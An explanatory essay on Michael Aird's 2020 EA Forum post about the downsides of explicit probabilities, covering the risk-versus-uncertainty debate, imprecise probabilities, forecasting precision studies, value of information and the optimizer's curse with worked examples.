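# Michael Aird's "Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities" and the debate over numeric estimates

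## What Aird's post argues

An explicit probability is a chance that someone states as a number, such as 20%, and uses to make a decision. The practice is uncontroversial for common events, such as when a doctor takes a screening test's error rate from the records of past patients. People disagree about using it for events that have no such record, such as a nuclear war that kills everyone, where the number can only express someone's judgement. Some think a rough number is still better than a vague phrase, while others think it makes a guess seem more reliable than it is.

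On 20 January 2020, Michael Aird posted *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Aird was new to the debate. He said he was no expert on these questions, had no background in economics, decision theory or philosophy, and was writing partly so that readers could point out his mistakes. By April he was writing for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

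The post grew out of a reader's question about what Aird meant by "uncertainty" in his writing on moral uncertainty. The question led him to write two posts. In *Risk and uncertainty* (2020), he argued that no sharp line divides the cases where we have probabilities from the cases where we have none. But people might still do better by acting as if the line existed. To address that possibility, Aird went through the standard objections to explicit probabilities in *Potential downsides* to see whether any of them would justify treating badly grounded probabilities as a separate category.

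### The seven downsides and the test

Besides single explicit probabilities, Aird discusses explicit probabilistic models, which are calculations that combine several stated numbers, such as an estimate of how much good a charity does per dollar. Everything that states no numbers he calls alternative approaches, and the label covers a snap gut feeling as well as weeks of careful qualitative discussion. He lists seven ways in which numbers can do harm:

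1. Producing a number can take more time and effort than reaching a judgement without one.
2. A number can leave out things that the estimator knows but cannot put into figures.
3. Stating a number can make people more confident than their evidence warrants.
4. People with a number in hand can underrate the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if they learn more first.
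5. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that is overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.
6. People who have seen a number drift towards it when they form their own view, which psychologists call anchoring.
7. Giving numbers can damage the reputation of those who give them.

For each downside, Aird asks whether the problem is worse with numbers than with the alternatives when the people using them are short of time and prone to bias. A person can be just as overconfident in saying "almost certainly" as in saying "95%", and in that case overconfidence is no reason to drop the number. Aird had already argued that an ideal reasoner should use whatever probabilities it has, however poor, so any case against numbers has to come from human limits.

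Aird concludes that using explicit probabilities or models, or trying to maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), has real downsides in practice. But overconfidence and undervalued information might be worse under the alternatives. The optimizer's curse, anchoring and harm to reputation may be more pronounced when the probabilities are less trustworthy (less well grounded), while the loss of intuitive knowledge may be more pronounced when they are more trustworthy. Only harm to reputation gives any argument for acting as if there were a binary divide between risk and uncertainty. Aird calls even that argument "quite unclear", and thinks it would give no reason to use the divide in one's own thinking. He therefore recommends abandoning the divide in our own thinking and in at least most communication. He would instead consider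 how trustworthy probabilities are, on a continuum, and the practical pros and cons of using numbers for actual people.

Aird set out to examine the downsides of using explicit probabilities. He did not weigh them against the benefits or conclude that estimates are usually worth making.

### The case against a binary distinction

Aird wants to abandon the distinction between "risk" and "(Knightian) uncertainty", which goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. In the version Aird quotes, risk covers cases where we can calculate a probability, such as the chance that a fair die shows a six, or estimate one from data, such as the chance that regular cancer screening gives a wrong diagnosis. Uncertainty covers cases with so many unique features that no data yield an objective probability, such as the danger from a new type of virus or the consequences of a military intervention. Many who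 draw the distinction add that reasoning with expected values is impossible or inappropriate in cases of uncertainty.

Aird replies that a sharp line would require some probabilities that we know for certain or some about which we know nothing, and he thinks neither kind exists. We can't be certain of the odds even for a die, because somebody may have swapped it or wear may have made it slightly favour one face. And we know something even about how many people a new virus will kill in the next twenty years. Aird points out that a toll between zero and one million is likelier than one between one trillion and one trillion and one million, since the Earth does not hold a trillion people. He also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments collected hundreds of events that clever people had called too unique for probabilities. The best forecasters gave well-calibrated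 chances for them, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Aird acknowledges that those questions covered only the next few years.

Aird admits that he cannot prove his premises, and he is less sure, with good reason, of the one about total ignorance. Where we have no evidence, he uses an "uninformative prior", a starting probability that favours no possibility over another. Yet later in the post he endorses an objection to spreading probability equally: there is often no natural way to decide which possibilities should count as equal. A well-known puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates this. A factory makes cubes with sides of between 0 and 1, and we know nothing else about it, so we have no basis for choosing whether to treat all lengths, all face areas or all volumes as equally likely. The probability of a side of at most ½ is ½ if we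 choose lengths, ¼ if we choose face areas (a side of ½ gives a face of ¼), and ⅛ if we choose volumes.

The objection to equal spreading comes from the philosopher Dominic Roser, whose paper on climate policy supplies much of Aird's case. Roser examines what people do when they think they have no probabilities. Besides spreading probability equally, they can use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, maximin is useless, because the worst possible outcome of every climate policy includes human extinction. Its defenders therefore consider only "realistic" outcomes, but calling an outcome realistic means judging that it is not too improbable, so they are still relying on probabilities. A third policy is to avoid any option that lacks probabilities. Roser tests this on two urns of lottery tickets, one with a known share of winners and one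 with an unknown share. Many people choose the first urn if its share is 50%, but under this rule they would also have to choose it if the share were 1%, which most will want to resist.

Aird concludes that nobody is forced to use these rules, since there is no sharp line. He quotes Roser, who compares throwing away a poorly grounded probability to a pilot with impaired sight closing her eyes because of the impairment. Neither Aird nor Roser thinks this settles how we should use the probabilities. Roser rejects expected utility theory, at least in the form that leaves no proper place for rights.

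One reader objected that a casino and a gambler with the same edge of about 3% are in different kinds of situation. The casino can count on its edge over a year of bets, but the gambler may go broke long before the odds even out, so knowing them is little help. Aird answered that the casino can't be sure of its 3% either, given card counters and disloyal staff, and that the gambler's problem is that ruin hurts far more than winning helps, which expected utility already captures. He conceded that he was partly attacking a straw man, because the reader had never claimed that the casino was absolutely certain. Another critic proposed using "risk" where the expected value is defined and finite, and "uncertainty" where it is not, in which case nobody could sell or insure the gamble. This distinction is sharp, and Aird's argument doesn't refute it, but it is hardly what most people mean when they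 call a new virus uncertain.

### Must ignorance become one number?

Even if Aird is right that we always know something, what we know may not amount to a single number. His trillion-deaths example shows that we can rank two wildly different forecasts, but a person can do that with no idea whether the chance of a million deaths is 2% or 20%.

Chris Smith had taken this side in April 2019. Smith had spent about two and a half years at GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, and for most of that time was the point person on its main cost-effectiveness analyses. He concluded that it is a mistake to understand all uncertainty through precise probabilities. He gives the example of Kyle, an atheist who says 2% when asked for the odds that an all-powerful god exists. Smith worries that people then treat this 2% like the 50% for a coin. A commenter replied that Bayesians, who regard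 probabilities as degrees of belief, already separate the two by their robustness, since new evidence would shift the 2% far more easily. Aird draws much the same distinction when he discusses trustworthiness. This answers the worry about coins, but it still represents Kyle's belief as one number with a caveat, and Smith doubts that ignorance has to take that form.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) formalizes the doubt by representing a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, called a representor. Each distribution stands for one defensible way of weighing the evidence. Outcome X counts as at least as likely as Y only if it is at least as likely under every distribution in the set. If the distributions rank X and Y differently, the answer is indeterminate, and the person suspends judgement. Under a decision rule called maximality, the person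 prefers action A to action B if and only if A has the higher expected utility under every distribution.

DiGiovanni's example is a pause in AI development that could lower existential risk or backfire, with the probability of lowering it ranging from 0.45 to 0.65. If a helpful pause scores +1, a harmful one −1 and no pause 0, a pause with probability *p* of helping has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. That is −0.10 at 0.45 and +0.30 at 0.65. Someone who settles on a best guess of 0.55 gets +0.10 and favours the pause. Under maximality, neither choice beats the other, and a little more evidence for the pause may not change that, because the whole range must be above 0.5 for the pause to win.

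Most of Aird's argument doesn't apply to this position. Ranges can be narrow or wide, so the position needs no binary distinction, and it keeps the information that Roser's pilot would lose by closing her eyes. It also counts against a suggestion Aird made in a footnote to *Risk and uncertainty*. Some philosophers hold that we are "clueless" about whether our actions do good in the long run. Aird thought this idea rested on the binary distinction or something very like it, and he hoped to rebut it with the same arguments. DiGiovanni's case for the possibility of cluelessness uses no such distinction, only ranges that are too wide to show whether an action does good.

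One objection is that choosing 0.45 rather than 0.44 as the end of a range is as arbitrary as choosing a single number. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends are vague and claims only that a range is less arbitrary than a point. He also refuses to average the range into one figure by giving more weight to the likelier parts, because he thinks those weights would be as hard to justify as the original number. He grants that the precise numbers Tetlock's forecasters give may capture real information about geopolitics, but he denies that this shows how precise to be about the far future, where nobody has a track record.

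In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton gives the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that silly, and Clifton infers that they already accept some imprecision and can only argue about how much. One reader replied that 0.5 is just as much a single number, and that the extra digits merely suggest a belief that hardly any evidence would shift. That reply seems fair, because someone can find the extra digits silly without being committed to representing beliefs as a set of probability functions.

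The more serious objection is that maximality permits too much. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that it cannot rank the Against Malaria Foundation above the Make-A-Wish Foundation once long-run effects count, because saving lives changes population growth, and the overall result is bad under some defensible ways of weighing the consequences. DiGiovanni attributes this problem to trying to count all consequences everywhere, and would let other moral reasons decide. That is a serious drawback for someone deciding which risk to spend money on.

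The dispute continued in August 2026, when the EA Forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* on DiGiovanni's later and stronger argument that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to compare actions at all. Will Aldred (2026), in *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, counted 76 essays and reported that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so this is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Magnus Vinding, one of the prize-winners, made an objection that Aird might have made, that under maximality a single distribution that ranks the options differently can turn a determinate verdict into an indeterminate one. Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the gap between the midpoints of two options' expected value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths.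 In the example of the pause, that is 0.10 divided by 0.20, a preference of 0.5 for pausing. One of the judges found the idea novel but doubted that anyone could set the ends of the ranges well enough to use it.

### Aird's verdict on making estimates

In a separate post from April 2020, the *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird gave his view on whether estimates are worth making. The post collects every existential risk estimate he could find. He listed many reasons to distrust them, including that a lot were quick guesses, and asked readers not to take them as gospel. He still judged them "likely better than nothing", and better than words like "plausible", perhaps by a very large margin. He later called the post "a bit too meandering and self-doubting" and preferred a five-minute talk he gave in June 2020.

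The talk begins with a listener who has a billion dollars to spend on protecting humanity's future and must choose which risk to spend it on. The choice depends partly on how likely each catastrophe is, which is very hard to estimate. Aird considers four ways to respond to this difficulty. One is to give up on having any beliefs about which risks are more likely, which he calls "a really, really terrible option" because it makes setting priorities impossible. Another is to ignore the experts and trust only oneself, which he calls "merely terrible" because one's own guesses share most of the weaknesses of theirs.

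Aird thinks staying qualitative is better, but still not the best option. A person who speaks of a "remote possibility" of extinction faces most of the same difficulties as one who gives a figure, and the phrase omits what matters for the decision. It could mean a chance of one in a billion, which we can safely ignore, or one in a hundred, which is too high to ignore. Two people may also agree on the phrase while meaning probabilities that differ by a factor of millions. Aird therefore recommends that people state specific estimates and that others adjust their beliefs in response.

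His objection to vague words is a good one, but it supports ranges as much as single numbers. Someone who puts a chance between one in a thousand and one in fifty has ruled out one in a billion. The talk's four responses don't include using a range, which is the response DiGiovanni defends.

Aird was more guarded in a later exchange with Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher who wanted many more estimates. He tentatively supported more numbers and less "vague-yet-defensible language" at the margin. He would not always require a figure, and often preferred to use one alongside intuitive, all-things-considered judgement. He thought that some effective altruists had used numbers overconfidently, "sometimes wildly so", and found it plausible, though far from certain, that the numbers had made the overconfidence worse. He also found it plausible that publishing an estimate could do more harm than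 good, in which case one could still make it privately. Gooen replied that nobody was defending badly made estimates. He said that even if a few estimates are worse than none, the aim should be to have lots of them and become mature enough to handle them.

Aird also cited the 2020 post in debates about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a key moral priority. In March 2021 he recommended it in a comment on an essay that criticized the strong form of that view and called for a culture of criticism and error-correction. He quoted its conclusions in full and added that numbers need not hinder such a culture and can support it, because a stated forecast gives critics a specific claim to challenge and can turn out to be clearly wrong.

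## Turning a private judgement into a number: time, lost knowledge and false precision

The first four of Aird's seven downsides can affect someone who never shows the number to anyone.

### Time

Aird begins with the most obvious downside, the time that explicit estimates take. GiveWell's researchers spend hundreds of hours a year on cost-effectiveness analysis. He thinks this is worthwhile because the results help direct tens of millions of dollars a year and because GiveWell adapts and reuses its models each year. Aird could also spend a few hours choosing headphones by listing the factors that matter and estimating each one for dozens of products, but little is at stake and he would probably never use the model again. He expects to do better by reading a few reviews and going with his gut.

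To use invented figures, if GiveWell's analysis makes $50 million of grants 1% more effective, it is worth $500,000, far more than a few hundred hours of staff time would cost. If three hours of modelling leads someone to a $100 pair of headphones that is 10% better, the gain is about $3 for each hour spent. This difference has little to do with the quality of the probabilities, since Aird thinks that after a few hours of research his headphone probabilities would be more trustworthy than many of GiveWell's.

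Making an explicit estimate may take more time than the headphones example suggests. In a comment on the post, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere wrote that explicit cost-effectiveness models might be useless until people have refined, shared, criticized and tested them. He did not know how long it takes for a model to beat intuition. If he is right, a half-finished model may be less useful than the intuition it replaces, and a private model never gets the criticism it needs. GiveWell puts its model online so that anyone can check the calculations, and Chris Smith spent a large part of his time on the work. GiveWell (2023) still does not expect its final figures to be literally true, and uses them to compare programmes.

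Ozzie Gooen thinks we should eventually use probabilities for most things. Aird asked him whether that included deciding what to put in a sandwich for the hundredth time. Gooen replied that people need not come up with new probabilities for most things on most days. He imagined an AI or a trusted committee saving people time by doing the calculations and giving them advice to follow.

### Knowledge that a model leaves out

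A model can also do harm when it takes almost no time to build. Aird imagines being an experienced firefighter who wants to know whether the floor beneath him will collapse. He makes up a formula that multiplies the heat of the building by the flimsiness of its construction, each on a scale from 0 to 1. He puts the heat at 0.6 and the flimsiness at 0.5, which gives a probability of collapse of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

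The example comes from a fire that the psychologist Gary Klein investigated. A lieutenant and his crew were fighting what they took for an ordinary kitchen fire when he became so uneasy that he ordered everyone out. The living room floor collapsed as they were leaving, because the fire was in a basement they didn't know about. The lieutenant believed that extrasensory perception had warned him. When Klein questioned him, he recalled that the room had been much hotter and much quieter than he expected. The floor had been muffling the noise of the fire below.

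Aird's formula leaves out the quietness, and the lieutenant could not have added it because he wasn't aware that it mattered. Adding a third factor for noise might have made the estimate worse. Quiet fires are usually small, so that factor would have lowered the probability of collapse, even though heat and quiet together were a sign of danger. The invented figures weaken the example a little, since a 30% chance of collapse is ample reason to leave. But a lieutenant who thought he was fighting a kitchen fire might well have chosen figures that gave a much lower answer.

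Klein has spent much of his career studying how experts use intuition successfully, and Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying how intuition fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, and the person must have had long practice there, with quick and clear feedback. They judged that firefighters and doctors work in fairly predictable environments, but that people forecasting share prices or long-term political events do not. They also warned that people can't tell good intuitions from bad ones by how confident they feel.

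These conditions explain why Aird thinks this downside is worst where probabilities are most trustworthy. People develop good intuitions from stable patterns, and they could base well-grounded probabilities on the same patterns if they could put the patterns into words. The lieutenant had learned the patterns but couldn't state them. A rule of using numbers for "risk" and intuition for "uncertainty" would therefore be wrong in his case.

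People can sometimes recover this kind of knowledge. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers then used those cues to train new nurses. A model could include the cues, but finding them took a research project, and a firefighter in a burning building doesn't have time to do that before making a decision.

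Aird thinks explicit models may often do better than intuition where the conditions for good intuition are not met. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from applying weak cues consistently. But Kahneman and Klein say that building such a rule requires a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome. Someone estimating the chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone has neither, so the review offers only modest support for the models Aird has in mind.

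The problem lies more with models than with single numbers, since the lieutenant could have turned his unease into "80%". Aird makes a similar point about things that are hard to measure. He imagines a donor, Alice, who is choosing between a charity that gives cash to very poor people and one that campaigns for policies to prevent suicide by pesticide. If she insists on numbers, she may ignore the second charity because she thinks nobody can estimate its effects. But she could use her best guesses, and GiveWell did build a model for the pesticide charity. Aird isn't sure whether guessing at the figures or arguing in words would make better use of what Alice knows.

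Another reader brought up the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that "fast and frugal" rules of thumb often perform better than formal quantitative models. The reader linked this to the trade-off between bias and variance. A complicated model fitted to a few cases picks up quirks of those cases and predicts new ones badly, while a simple rule misses part of the real pattern but its predictions vary less. Aird's reply, which he called "kneejerk", was that if we can predict that a rule of thumb will be more accurate even with unlimited time to calculate, we can build that fact into the explicit model. If Gigerenzer means only that such rules are often better in practice, Aird totally agrees. This is a large concession, since his post is about practice. But Gigerenzer's argument is mainly against complexity, and a simple rule can also produce a number.

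### Does a number make people overconfident?

Smith argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that treating hunches like well-grounded probabilities can make us believe we have a well-understood method for making decisions when we don't. He thinks many people, including effective altruists, place unwarranted confidence in anything that looks mathematical or scientific. To show how weak a basis these numbers can have, he estimates the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a brain in software) in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

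Daniela Waldhorn made a related objection while studying invertebrate consciousness for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She thought the state of knowledge was "not mature enough for any informative numerical estimation". Scientists have studied fruit flies in some depth but barely looked at many other species. She warned that numbers could oversimplify the problem and make people underestimate the need for more research.

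Aird is "somewhat sympathetic" but replies that we can express doubt with numbers too. We can use a probability distribution instead of a single figure, make its intervals as wide as we like, and choose a shape that reflects what we are unsure about. We can also run a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when we vary the inputs within plausible limits, and draw graphs that make the uncertainty hard to ignore.

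Smith's example shows that this can change the estimate as well as add a caveat. If he gives equal weight to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the average is 0.37%, or about 1 in 270. This average is the right figure for an expected value calculation, and it is almost four times the compromise he settled on.

Aird concedes that people may do all of this and still fix on the point estimate, "just due to human psychology", but he doubts that the resulting overconfidence would generally be worse than when people rely on intuition. In survey experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*), national security professionals became more overconfident when they put their own estimates into numbers, especially those who were poor at estimating. This fits Smith's worry better than Aird's view that using numbers could either increase or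 reduce overconfidence, although it doesn't show what happens when people also state wide intervals.

### What rounding throws away

People often try to avoid looking overconfident by rounding a number off or replacing it with a phrase such as "unlikely". If the finer digits are false precision, this should not make forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

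The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a list of expressions running from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score after rounding.

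| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Trained people working in groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% |

Superforecasters, the people whom the project ranked in the top 2% each year, had such large percentage losses partly because their errors were small to begin with. Someone who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding that forecast to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The median losses for superforecasters were smaller, at 141.7%, 54.7% and 10.2%. Ordinary forecasters lost accuracy too, and the researchers found no sign that only highly educated or numerate people could make useful fine distinctions, although an hour of training in probability helped.

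For most people, then, two or three categories are too few, but seven are nearly enough. The case for precision is weakest for very small probabilities. When people other than superforecasters gave a probability below about 14%, rounding it to the midpoint of that range made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. Many estimates of existential risk fall in this range.

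There are other reasons to doubt that the result carries over to long-range questions. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions from their data about forecasts over several years. The finding held for both the shorter and the longer periods within the tournament, but all of those were short. The tournament also scored its forecasters, while nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study shows how much information the numbers contained but not whether the same people would have been less overconfident if they had reasoned in words.

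### Saying how far an estimate might move

Gregory Lewis's *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020) proposes keeping the precise number and adding how far it is likely to move with further work. For example, someone might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12% and add that they would expect their estimate to move by 6 percentage points after another five hours of work. Rounding to 10% would hide how unsure they are and introduce an error of one sixth into any later calculation that multiplies by that figure.

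The extra statement gives the estimate's resilience, Lewis's term for the robustness that distinguishes Kyle's 2% from the 50% for a coin toss. The changes someone expects from more work must average to zero. Someone whose estimate is 12% can think more work is equally likely to move it to 6% or 18%, but if they expect to end up at 18%, they should say 18% now.

Lewis also defends precision that the rounding study could not show to be useful. Most forecasters did not do significantly worse when their numbers were rounded to the nearest 10%. He thinks the loss was probably real but too small to detect, because if people's guesses contain any information, discarding part of it shouldn't help on average. This is plausible for forecasters who are only slightly wrong, but less convincing for those whose very low probabilities are systematically too low, because the study found that moving such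 probabilities towards the middle could help.

For questions about the far future, how resilient an estimate seems depends heavily on what further work one has in mind. Someone could think for five more hours about the chance of extinction by 2100 and hardly change their estimate because they found no new evidence, so the estimate would seem resilient despite being badly grounded. Lewis's other version, in which the person predicts what a better forecaster would say, handles this better. They might say 12%, but be 95% sure only that the median superforecaster's estimate would be between 0 and 45%. One commenter asked whether people who are good at estimating probabilities are also good at estimating how far those probabilities will move, which may be a separate skill. Another preferred plain ranges, because someone building a model could easily copy the 12% and forget the rest. Lewis would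 not do any of this for a trip to the shops.

### What is more information worth?

Waldhorn fears that numbers discourage research, a concern about the value of information. Aird answers that explicit models let us calculate how much learning more would be worth and which uncertainty to investigate first. Without numbers, we can only say in general terms that more research would be useful.

Suppose option A yields 10 for certain, while option B yields 30 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. B has an expected value of 0.3 × 30 = 9, so someone who has to choose now and wants the highest expected value takes A. If they could first find out whether B will succeed, they would take B if it will and A if it won't, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. The information is therefore worth up to 16 − 10 = 6. Real research is usually worth less because it seldom settles the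 question completely.

But this answer depends on the 0.3, which is the number in doubt. If B's chance of paying is 0.1, the person can expect 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 with the information and 10 without it, so the information is worth 2. If the chance is 0.5, they would choose B even without the information and expect 15. With it they can expect 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, so it is worth 5. The value peaks at about 6.7 when the chance is one in three, which makes the two options equally good. A person who puts the chance at 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.3 will value the information at a third of what it is worth.

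Overconfidence also leads people to undervalue research that can improve the estimate of B's chance but can't reveal whether B will pay. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, which averages 0.3. Someone who learns that it is 0.1 takes A for 10, and someone who learns that it is 0.5 takes B for an expected 15. The average is 12.5, compared with 10 from choosing A without the research, so the research is worth 2.5. Someone who treats 0.3 as exact will calculate that the research is worth nothing. Someone who allows only for 0.25 or 0.35, equally likely, will value it at 0.25, a tenth of the right amount.

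That is how a number could lead to too little research, as Waldhorn fears. Aird's remedy, a distribution, works only if the person makes it wide enough, and an overconfident person probably won't. But a person without numbers can also fail to look for more evidence. In the 2017 experiments, decision makers who received probabilities as numbers were more open to gathering information than those who received them in words.

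## The optimizer's curse

Aird's fifth downside arises only when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. That option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are not too high on average.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their model, each option has a true value μ, which is the expected value an analyst would reach with unlimited time and money. The analyst has only an estimate V, which equals μ plus an error. The estimates are unbiased, so the error for any given option averages zero. But an option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive, so the chosen option's V exceeds its μ on average. Smith and Winkler call this average gap the expected disappointment.

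In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0, and the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

Yakov Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the average gap can't be negative. If C is the chosen option and B is the truly best one, C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and C's true value is no higher than B's. C's gap, its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. Which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates, so B's gap averages zero, and C's must average zero or more.

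The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, because the best one needs less luck to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler simulated this too, but a mistake in their simulation made the disappointment look much smaller than it is. According to their 2007 correction, if the three true values are 1.0 apart, the disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 2.0 apart, the disappointment is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

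Errors that the estimates share do less harm. If several plans for developing an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil there is, a bad guess raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it does little to make the wrong plan rank first.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull every estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. The analyst states a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values, with mean *m* and standard deviation τ. If the errors have standard deviation σ and everything is normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

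*m* + *w*(V − *m*), where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight *w* is close to 1 when the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when the errors are large. The three worthless options in the example don't differ in true value, so τ and *w* are both 0 and every estimate shrinks to 0, their true value. The corrected figure for a given estimate is the average true value of the options that get that estimate. Picking the option with the highest corrected figure therefore causes no disappointment on average, if the analyst has the right prior and the right σ.

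Shrinking the estimates can also change which option ranks first. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and τ is 1. A speculative option has an estimate of 3 with σ = 2, so its weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and its corrected estimate is 0.6. A well-studied option has an estimate of 1.5 with σ = 0.5, so its weight is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and its corrected estimate is 1.2. The correction takes the speculative option's estimate from twice the well-studied option's to half of it. If both options had the same σ, their estimates would shrink in the same proportion and keep their order.

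### The sentence Aird withdrew

In the first version of his post, Aird wrote that even for someone who is extremely uncertain, the curse "doesn't mean you should change your preference ordering", only that they should be far less sure of it. Two readers quoted the sentence back to him the next day. Ozzie Gooen was sure that adjusting for the curse could sometimes move an option with an extreme estimate below its rivals, though he guessed that this would be rare without extreme outliers, "which, to be fair, we do have with EA". Another reader, Ramiro, suggested that someone with a limited budget might prefer a somewhat worse option with low variance.

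On 23 January 2020 Aird removed the sentence and told Ramiro he now thought it was wrong. He had been imagining someone who had already adjusted for how uncertain each estimate was, but he hadn't said so. In the current version of the post, he says the curse can be a reason to choose a different option if we have reason to believe the top estimate is more uncertain than the others and haven't modelled that.

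Aird thought Ramiro's point was really about diminishing returns. Someone who is broke and urgently needs $1,000 may sensibly turn down a small chance of a fortune, whether or not the curse applies. That seems right. The reversal in the example above doesn't depend on this caution, because the well-studied option has the higher expected value once the analyst has corrected both estimates.

### How large is the effect?

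In *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. The programmes' true effects averaged 0 lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in the evaluator's estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the top-ranked programme by about 50 lives, or roughly 25%. That programme was truly the best in slightly more than half of the runs.

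titotal then made half the programmes speculative by giving them errors four times as large, with a standard deviation of 200, while drawing their true effects from the same distribution as before. A speculative programme now had the highest estimate 93% of the time. When the evaluator chose between the best-looking speculative programme and the best-looking grounded one, the choice was wrong about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes altogether saved nearly twice as many lives as trusting the ranking.

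The correct weights in this simulation are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the example above. After applying them, the evaluator picked a grounded programme 90% of the time and chose correctly 75% of the time. Using these weights also saved more lives than excluding all speculative programmes, because a few of those programmes had estimates high enough to rank first even after shrinking.

Aird's revised condition needs a small amendment for the same reason. The weight depends on the ratio of σ to τ, so a large error alone doesn't justify heavy shrinking. As titotal points out, if one field's errors are twice as large as another's but its projects also differ twice as much in true value, the estimates in both fields should get the same weight.

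In March 2026 titotal varied the assumptions. With errors of 200 for every programme, the top-ranked one actually saved 85 lives per million dollars, compared with 181 when the errors were 50. A donor with $100 million could therefore spend up to $53 million on research that reduced the errors from 200 to 50 and still save as many lives as without the research. General pessimism was a poor substitute for research, because cancelling the curse required underestimating every programme by an average of about 350 lives, which is more than the best programmes actually save. Dividing the money among several top programmes reduced the overestimate, but in most versions it saved fewer lives. The curse almost disappeared when the true effects had very long tails, because the best programme was then so far ahead that errors seldom changed which one ranked first.

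### Where does the prior come from?

titotal could apply the right weights because he had chosen τ and σ himself. Luke Muehlhauser, later an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had called the Bayesian solution "straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Chris Smith, the former GiveWell analyst, disagreed in his 2019 critique. He accepts that the method may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of past data on both its estimates and the results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) deals with a case of this kind, using a model that shrinks the results of many experiments by different amounts. But few philanthropists have such data. Nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most programmes, and many of the causes that interest effective altruists are new.

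Smith calls the proposed solution a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something we don't usually have, in this case a well-grounded prior.

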